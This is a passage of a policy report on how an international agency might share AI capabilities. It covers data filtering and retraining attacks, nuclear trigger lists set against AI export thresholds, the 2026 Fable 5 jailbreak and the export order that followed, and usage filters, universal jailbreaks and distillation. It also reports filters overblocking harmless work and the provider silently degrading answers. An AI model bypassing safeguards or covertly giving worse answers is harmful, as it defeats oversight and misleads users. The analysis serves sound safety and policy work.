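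It is also unclear how far a model's knowledge of one virus carries over to others. The species left out of the Evo 2 retraining was a close relative of those included. Maiwald and colleagues compared whole families and found that removing some from training did little to a model's performance on the others. If a model needs data on a particular family to work with it, restricting access to that data would help. But *ViroBench* (2026) tested models on sorting viruses by type and host, and one model did well although its training data had contained no viral sequences. The researchers suggest that it learned from fragments of old viruses embedded in the genomes of other organisms. A filter that looked only for viruses would miss those fragments.

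### Supplying the missing texts at the time of use

A model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

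O'Brien and colleagues argue that this adds little danger where a person could find the same passage without the model. That is fair for questions that one abstract can answer, but less convincing for a model that can search hundreds of papers, reconcile them and plan the work. None of the small models in these experiments could do that. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

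A provider that keeps the weights could use the same weakness by hosting a filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only for vetted users.

### Narrow facts and general skills

The evidence that knowledge can be removed is strongest for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why data filtering worked on biology when other researchers had mixed results with toxic language. A model can produce toxic language without any specific knowledge, and models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into producing it. A detailed laboratory fact is hard to guess if it appears in none of the training texts.

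Cybersecurity depends much more on general skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether data filtering can limit abilities as intertwined as attacking and defending computers. Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity module, but that module had learned from research papers, and their test measured how well the model predicted more such papers. General programming stayed in the rest of the network. The experiment therefore shows that developers can remove knowledge of what security researchers write, but not that they can remove the ability to find a flaw in a program.

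Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking came from general improvements. If so, leaving texts on hacking out of the training data would probably not have prevented it. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects instead that Anthropic put serious effort into training the model on hacking tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. If Beren is right, a developer could release a less dangerous model by skipping that training, although someone with the weights and enough compute might add it later.

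Another Anthropic model provides tentative evidence that some separation is possible. ITPro reports that the company experimented with reducing hacking skills while training Claude Opus 4.7. TheZvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model to be about as good at hacking as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and more capable overall. This would be the most relevant evidence, since Opus 4.7 is near the frontier, but without a normally trained version for comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's effort kept hacking skill from rising with overall capability.

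Skill at AI research is probably at least as hard to remove, though none of these experiments tested this. A developer could leave papers on AI out of the training data, but the model would still need to write code, do mathematics and interpret experiments for its ordinary users, and a researcher could give it the missing papers. For both cybersecurity and AI research, a sharing programme should assume that a model that is very useful for programming still has much of the dangerous skill.

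### What small models cannot show

By the same rule of thumb, O'Brien and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train each model. The largest training runs have probably used more than 4,000 times as many. Models as small as those in these experiments cannot do most of the things that worry governments, so the researchers measured stand-ins, such as multiple-choice scores or how well a model predicts medical text. These measures can understate or overstate how useful a model would be to someone planning harm.

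Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that the gap between ordinary models and those with knowledge removed widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger altered models were still better than the smaller ones at the skills targeted for removal. Danger depends on what a model can do, so a filtered frontier model could be far less capable in those skills than an unfiltered model of the same size and still be more dangerous than any small model.

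Larger models may also work out missing facts from harmless texts, and nobody knows how much material they would need. Roland and colleagues have not tested how well their modules work after developers train a model to follow instructions, as they do with nearly every commercial model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used the modules in any Claude model and may never use them.

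### What to ask of a "cleaned" model

A developer may offer an agency a model with the dangerous knowledge supposedly removed. The agency should ask for tests of the exact weights it would share, since results from a smaller related model do not apply to them. It should also ask for a version trained the same way but without the filtering, or the closest model the developer has, because testers need that comparison to measure what the removal did. Only the testers should have access to the unfiltered model.

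Someone other than the developer should also test the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called modular training promising for open-weight models in a July 2026 company statement, but argued that mandatory testing before release should establish whether developers can reduce these models' risks. A government institute or another independent group could run the tests if it had the weights and a confidential account of what the developer removed. Developers do not readily give such accounts. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI had announced filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of its open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that the companies "don't really tell you anything".

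The testers should examine the model in five conditions:

1. As delivered, with questions the developer has never seen and practical tasks as well as multiple choice. For cybersecurity, the tasks should involve real programs.
2. After ordinary fine-tuning of the kind recipients will do, such as adding a language.
3. After determined retraining on the removed subject, by people trying to restore it.
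4. With the missing texts and a search tool supplied.
5. With retraining and supplied texts combined, since this defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

Tests should also cover the related skills that recipients want. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology may be little help to a country trying to control an epidemic.

The agency should base the amount of retraining in its tests on what a plausible misuser could spend, including on collecting data. Ten thousand steps are too few when they cost less than 100 dollars. For weights that anyone can download, 100,000 dollars would be a more serious test, and a government could spend far more. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, 100,000 dollars would buy more than enough compute to train one of O'Brien's models from scratch. Removal can therefore protect only models that are too expensive to replace, and only while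 no comparable unfiltered model is available to download.

The testers should report how much of the dangerous ability returned at each level of spending, and keep their methods confidential. If the ability returns within the budget, the agency should treat the weights as though they still contained it.

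## Writing the control list for nuclear items, chips and AI models

An agency that cannot reliably remove dangerous capabilities from a model before sharing it has to decide which models, chips and services to supply freely, which to supply only on conditions, and which to withhold. Nuclear suppliers have kept a written list for this purpose since 1974. Governments have tried several kinds of list for AI, but in June 2026 the United States restricted two models by name without using a list.

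### The nuclear trigger list

The nuclear control list grew out of one paragraph of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Its members promise not to supply a country without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce fissionable material, unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen supplier governments met informally in Vienna from 1971 to 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant. Documents collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026) show that they also wanted fair commercial competition. Without it, a supplier that insisted on safeguards could lose the contract to one that did not.

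The Zangger Committee's list came out in September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test. Listed items can still be exported, but exporting them "triggers" a requirement for safeguards, which extends to any nuclear material that the equipment produces, processes or uses. Under such a rule, Canada could have sold India the CIRUS reactor only if inspectors could track the plutonium it produced.

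India's test also led seven governments to begin meeting in London in 1975, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published guidelines in 1978, with their own trigger list, as IAEA document INFCIRC/254. According to the group's description in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), members use the "especially designed or prepared" test to decide whether an item belongs on the trigger list. Since 1992 they have also required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the purchase.

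Ordinary industrial goods fail that test, even when they would be useful to a bomb maker. The group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, and in the early 1990s its members learned that one NPT country, evidently Iraq, had bought unlisted goods and used them to build items on the trigger list. In 1992 they added a separate list of dual-use items, such as precision machine tools. The trigger list gives illustrative examples and leaves officials some room for judgement. The dual-use list is definitive and narrowly worded, and covers only items that are "significant" and "controllable", because a factory making aircraft parts needs to know exactly whether its order requires a licence. In 2004 the group added a "catch-all" rule that lets a government block the export of an unlisted item that may be meant for a weapons programme.

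The group now has 48 member governments but no secretariat, budget or legal force. Each government decides on its own export licences. A government that refuses a sale tells the others so that they can refuse it too, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls a no-undercut policy. Members can also agree to exceptions. In 2008 they allowed exports to India's inspected civilian facilities, although India has nuclear weapons and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities.

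### Stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing

Suppliers set stricter terms for the two most dangerous steps. The guidelines published by the IAEA (2011) added specific criteria to an older, vaguer call for restraint. In the later text, the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), a supplier should not authorise the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the recipient, at the least:

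- belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it
- has no serious breach of its safeguards agreement under consideration by the IAEA's Board
- follows the group's guidelines and has reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council
- has signed an agreement with the supplier that rules out explosive use, accepts permanent safeguards and restricts resale
- has agreed standards for guarding the plant
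- has committed itself to the IAEA's safety standards

For an enrichment plant, the supplier should also seek a binding promise that the recipient will not enrich above 20 percent, and should design the plant to make exceeding that limit as difficult as practicable. If the technology is already well established, the supplier should avoid handing over the know-how for designing and making the machines, so that the recipient can run the plant but not copy it.

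The ban on copying is probably more useful than the 20 percent limit, because uranium enriched to 20 percent has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for weapons-grade material. The ban is also similar to hosted access to AI models, which lets customers use a model without receiving its weights.

### Why physical descriptions work

A trigger list works because its entries describe physical objects. An exporter can compare a centrifuge part with a written specification, a customs officer can inspect the part, and very few honest buyers want it for anything except enriching uranium. The descriptions also stay accurate for years. The Zangger Committee added detail on centrifuges in 1984 and made its largest expansion of the enrichment section in 1994, whereas a list of AI models would be useless if it went ten years between major revisions.

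Some nuclear entries still depend on the buyer's purpose. In 2020 the committee stopped controlling graphite that the buyer does not intend for a reactor, and in November 2025 it did the same for heavy water and deuterium, the form of hydrogen in heavy water. An exporter of these materials has to find out how the customer will use them, and the customer may lie.

Suppliers can also make the export of a listed nuclear item conditional on the buyer accepting IAEA safeguards, because the agency already has inspectors, accounting rules and standard agreements. No comparable system exists for AI, so the supplier of a listed model can ask for little beyond the buyer's promises.

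A general-purpose model is not "especially designed or prepared" for an attack, so AI controls have to set precise technical limits, as the nuclear dual-use list does. For models, governments have mostly based these limits on training compute.

### Compute thresholds and chip controls

The US Commerce Department made the first attempt to put model weights on an export list with its diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export a model's weights only if they were unpublished and training had taken more than 10^26 operations. It exempted any model less powerful than the best one with published weights, so models would have dropped off the list as open models improved.

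The rule also capped chip exports to particular countries. The new administration rescinded it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the administration complained that the rule had "stifled American innovation".

Other laws use similar numbers for a different purpose.

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of passing it |
|---|---|---|
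| US diffusion rule (rescinded) | More than 10^26 operations, closed weights only | Licence needed to export the weights |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Law presumes "systemic risk"; developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Developer must publish safety information, with fuller duties if its revenue exceeds 500 million dollars a year |
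| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety framework and report incidents |

The European and state laws require developers to look for dangers in their models and report them to the authorities, but they do not stop anyone from sending a model abroad. A badly placed threshold therefore does less harm than it would in an export ban. The European threshold also creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is harmless even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

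Chips are easier to describe, and the United States has restricted their export since 2022. The main measure it uses is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls apply. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy towards China and agreed to consider licences case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, provided their memory speed was also under a set limit. The change made the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, eligible for this review.

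A chip entry is therefore as physically precise as an entry on a nuclear list. But the score describes what the chip can do, not how its owner uses it, and the control applies mainly when the chip is sold.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer protections, to a small group of organisations defending computer networks. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing.

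Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's protections. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials and Anthropic spoke repeatedly the next day, and at 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

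Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Better identity checks at login would not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have had to know the nationality of people it had never dealt with. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model indirectly, through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent that their employer has connected to it.

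Officials gave several reasons for the order. One told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the jailbreak had raised national security concerns and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official calling export controls "a last resort".

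Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of events. A source close to the company told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the government gave no details in its first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter had not specified the security concern, and that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws. It argued that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and transparent process set out in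 law.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Administration officials and Anthropic described the jailbreak very differently. The officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes a prompt that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

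Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check. The government has not published any evidence against the result, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign attacker could have used another model to get anything the order withheld.

The government had a reasonable worry, though. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without its protections. If those protections were easy to bypass, Fable would carry much of the same risk. The first demonstration was harmless, but the next might not be, and officials had only a day or so to decide. These concerns could justify asking for a short pause while experts examined the technique. They are a weaker argument for an order based on nationality,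 since American criminals can use a jailbreak too.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the names "at any time". The government had given up on checking each user's nationality and was relying on trusted employers instead, an approach that a provider can actually carry out. Mythos 5 had fewer protections than Fable, which remained unavailable, but it came back first because fewer people could use it and the government knew who they were.

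The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new usage filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new protections and found them "extraordinarily strong".

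Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for future releases. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's final letter allowed the department to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, but gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

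OpenAI was also affected. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. A foreign ministry or hospital that relied on either company had no part in these negotiations. This is a serious problem for a sharing programme, because recipients who can lose a benefit within hours have a strong reason to want their own model.

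### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals.

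The law is less clear on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model, Fable. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

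The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. The essay calls this unconvincing because the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country already exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer can reverse-engineer it. A company filed a lawsuit on 23 June arguing that hosted access is not an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of laws written for transfers of technology.

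A drafter can avoid ambiguity by stating whether an entry for an AI model covers the weights, the use of a hosted model, or particular answers. The diffusion rule's entry covered only weights. An entry for hosted use would need different conditions because the provider keeps control of the model.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The June order did not mention compute, and a compute threshold could not have distinguished Fable from Mythos, because they came from the same training run. Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, not the protections around it.

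It is also sensitive to details unrelated to danger. At six operations per weight for each token, training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

which is just under the American threshold. Training on 35 trillion tokens instead takes 1.05 × 10^26, just over it. Nobody would expect the second model to be noticeably more dangerous than the first.

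Every threshold has borderline cases like this. A bigger problem is that models below the threshold can acquire dangerous skills in several ways. As training becomes more efficient, developers can match this year's controlled model next year with less compute. They can also use distillation to give a smaller model some of a larger one's skill without repeating the original training run. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to address distillation by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

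Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies, and the compute this takes doesn't count towards a training threshold. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so the model with 500 billion weights needs about 10^12 operations per token. With 10^24 operations, roughly 1 percent of its training compute, it would produce a trillion tokens of reasoning and attempted solutions, as much text as several million books.

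Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold was sensible, but the drafters had to know in advance which specialities to worry about.

Defenders of thresholds generally accept that compute is a rough measure, but argue that it works as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, an outsider can check it without expert knowledge of hacking or biology, and almost every university and small company falls well below the threshold. Testers can then concentrate on the few models that remain. This is a good defence of the European law, where exceeding the threshold leads to testing, but a much weaker defence of the diffusion rule, where exceeding it led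 directly to a licence requirement. A first filter also needs to be paired with a way to cover models below the threshold, like the Commission's power to designate smaller models, or it will keep missing the same kinds of danger.

Testing requires a finished model, which someone may already have stolen, and a weak test can miss a skill that a patient user would find. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy stops developers from training for the test, but it also prevents other governments from checking the result. An international agency would need tests that its members could at least inspect in confidence.

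### What a drafter can control

An entry can control a named item, a quantity, a tested capability or a user.

| Basis of control | Nuclear example | AI example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Centrifuge parts | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name | Everyone knows what the entry covers | Misses a rival's equal or next month's successor |
| Quantity | Enrichment limited to 20 percent | 10^25 or 10^26 training operations; a chip's performance score | Easy to calculate in advance | Danger can move below the number |
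| Tested capability | Whether a given fuel could explode without further enrichment | Whether a model can carry out an attack | Closest to the actual danger | Needs a finished model and reliable tests |
| User | A country with safeguards on all its nuclear activities | Organisations named in Lutnick's annex | Trusted users can receive more | The provider must know who is using the model |

The nuclear guidelines combine these. An item on the trigger list starts the process, the buyer's safeguards agreement decides whether the sale can go ahead, and an enrichment plant comes with a limit on quantity as well. An AI agency could build its entry for model weights in a similar way:

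1. Require developers to register any model above 10^25 operations, any biological model above 10^23, and any model distilled or fine-tuned from a registered one. Let the agency's experts add others.
2. Test each registered model on specified dangerous tasks, and compare it with the best model that anyone can already download. If it offers no significant extra help, take it off the list.
3. If it does offer such help, withhold the weights and consider hosted access, with more capability for organisations that the agency has checked. The conditions should depend on things a provider can verify, such as an employer and a named person responsible for the account. Nationality is a poor condition, especially for a programme that exists to serve foreigners.
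4. State who can change the entry, on what evidence, how much notice recipients get, and how they can appeal. An emergency suspension should end after a fixed number of days unless the agency publishes its reasons for continuing it.

The comparison in the second step matters most. Anthropic has proposed a similar one for jailbreaks, scoring each partly on how much more it lets users do than they could with existing tools. By that measure, the technique that took Fable offline would have scored low.

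AI companies would also need a version of the no-undercut policy. If one company refuses a customer because of evidence of misuse, and a competitor sells that customer an equally capable model, the refusal achieves little. Nuclear suppliers can share their refusals through governments that have met for fifty years. AI companies would have to report theirs to the agency, which would need rules to protect customers from false accusations and to stop companies from using the system against their rivals' clients.

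## Sharing access to hosted AI applications

Hosted access lets people use an AI model while its weights stay on the provider's computers. An agency can therefore let others use a model even if it would never hand over the weights.

A country such as Belarus is in a similar position, because it runs its reactors on Russian fuel and owns no enrichment plant. The main difference is what stops the customer from misusing the supply.

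| | Reactor fuel | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier keeps | The enrichment plant | The weights |
| What the customer gets | Fuel rods | Answers |
| Main barrier to misuse | The customer would need an enrichment or reprocessing plant | The provider screens each request |
| How outsiders check | Inspectors count the rods | The provider scans or reads the traffic |
| If the supplier stops | The reactor can run for months on the fuel it has | The service ends at once |

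The barrier around reactor fuel is physical, so it holds even when the supplier isn't monitoring it. The provider of a hosted model has to separate the benefit from the danger with every request, and will sometimes get it wrong. But the provider can stop a customer halfway through a task, while a fuel supplier such as Russia cannot disable a fuel rod it has already delivered.

### One model with two sets of permissions

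Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different usage filters, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. At launch, Anthropic set Fable's filters to detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If a filter detected one of these, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

Vetted organisations get the same model with some of the filters off. The first Mythos users defended computer networks, so Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for them. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

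Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had outlined much the same idea in 2023. He suggested in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that countries accepting international controls on AI could get easier access to capable models for scientific discovery, "just not to make biological weapons".

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's filters affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. It also began storing all traffic on the two models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train new models on these records and to log each time a person looked at them.

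### What the filters cost honest users

The 5 percent is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses. If 2 percent of sessions concerned biology and the filters rerouted all of them, biologists would lose the model entirely even with an average well under 5 percent. A sharing programme for hospitals or laboratories should ask what share of sessions is rerouted among users like its own.

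Nearly all the people affected are also likely to be honest. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the filters catch all of these while rerouting 5 percent of sessions overall. Out of a million sessions, they would reroute 50,000, of which 100 would be malicious and 49,900 would belong to people doing nothing wrong.

Anthropic accepts many of these errors on purpose. It sets the filters to block requests that are probably harmless as well as dangerous ones, and calls the extra blocking a safety margin. A user who gets just past the filter then usually reaches only harmless material. The company made the margin unusually wide for Fable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because perfecting the filters first would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

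Even experts find it hard to separate beneficial work in biology from dangerous work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked everything resembling work on toxins or germs would also block a lot of medical work.

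Rerouting a user to another capable model is much better than refusing to answer, provided the user knows about the switch. At first, Anthropic also restricted Fable's help with developing frontier language models without telling users when this happened. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. Even if few requests are affected, a ministry cannot evaluate a service if the provider may be secretly giving it worse answers.

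### How the terms changed by November 2026

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms, and support doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

The next version, Fable 5.1, came out at the start of September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that programmers using its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filters, partly because the company now allowed searches for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write attacks still went to weaker models.

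Anthropic also gave way on data retention less than three months after introducing the 30-day rule. It announced a system in which business customers store the records on cloud computers they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are still the same model, and that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through two vetting programmes, which the company had recently expanded.

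Everyday users gained most from these changes. A nurse in any of the company's markets could ask Fable far more in November than in June, but a virologist still needed Mythos. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. For an international agency, this is the most serious gap in the arrangement, because a laboratory facing an outbreak outside the US may need the capabilities that the filters block.

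### How dangerous skills can still leak

Users can sometimes get past a filter. The most serious bypass is a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before Fable's launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a programme that paid for discoveries, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. In a separate Anthropic test, the filters stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them.

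Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can notice and stop an attacker before the method spreads. This is a sensible aim for a hosted model as long as someone monitors the traffic, because the provider can repair a filter the same day but can't repair weights that someone has downloaded.

Distillation is a different kind of leak, because the person collecting the answers may want to copy the model's skills rather than use any one answer. A distiller can reproduce some of a model's abilities from its answers and then release the copy without filters, whereas nobody can reconstruct a centrifuge from a fuel rod. Anthropic reports that distillers often work on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. The company filters for signs of distillation, and in Fable 5.1 it blocked new accounts from using one well-known method.

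An agency could make distillation harder to spot if it bought access in bulk and passed it on to fifty ministries under one account. The provider would see a huge number of varied requests from a single customer, which is roughly what distillation looks like. The agency should give each institution its own account, or at least label each one's requests so that the provider can tell them apart.

Filters and refusal training can also be weaker in languages where developers have little text for training and testing. A programme that serves speakers of such languages should have fluent testers check the filters in each one, both for harmful requests that get through and for ordinary medical questions that are blocked.

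All of this also depends on the provider keeping the weights secure. Scharre told CyberScoop that a single person could leak the model.

### Trials of novices with AI help

Whether leaks matter depends on how much an AI model adds to what a person could do with a search engine. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, recounts a result that gave reason to worry by early 2025: OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But answering these questions is different from doing the laboratory work.

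Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the difference directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of summer 2025, with usage filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

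Very few people completed the three core tasks, only four of the 77 with AI help (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

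The headline figures are less reassuring than they look. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A fivefold effect from those models is therefore unlikely, but a doubling remains possible. A real attacker would also face the obstacle of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants in the trial did not have to do.

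On computer-based tasks, the effect was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, and those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The novices with AI help beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that experts had also tried, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The models had protections, yet 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. But the models' filters dated from 2025, and Anthropic has since made its own much broader.

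The novices in Hong's trial may have failed partly because the models gave them bad advice, so the two studies may not show that hands-on skill is the main barrier, or that no chatbot will remove it. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND reexamined the trial's transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so this obstacle is shrinking. But the reanalysis measured the quality of advice, not how many novices would succeed with a better adviser.

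Anthropic's assessments of newer models are more worrying. The company concluded that Fable 5, without its filters, could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic loses paying customers by blocking biology requests, so it has some reason not to exaggerate the danger. In September it also judged that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor in this area but still below the company's next risk tier.

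More skill among novices would not lead to proportionally more disasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is only an informed guess, but a doubling would be a very large harm to weigh against the convenience of unfiltered access. An agency should not relax biology filters based on a trial that used models from mid-2025, but it could help pay for a larger trial with current models.

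### Whether an agency would be redundant

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that an agency might have nothing to add to the hosted models companies already sell. Software spreads more easily than physical technology, incomes are rising in many poorer countries, and by January 2025 the best-known chatbots were available in most of the world.

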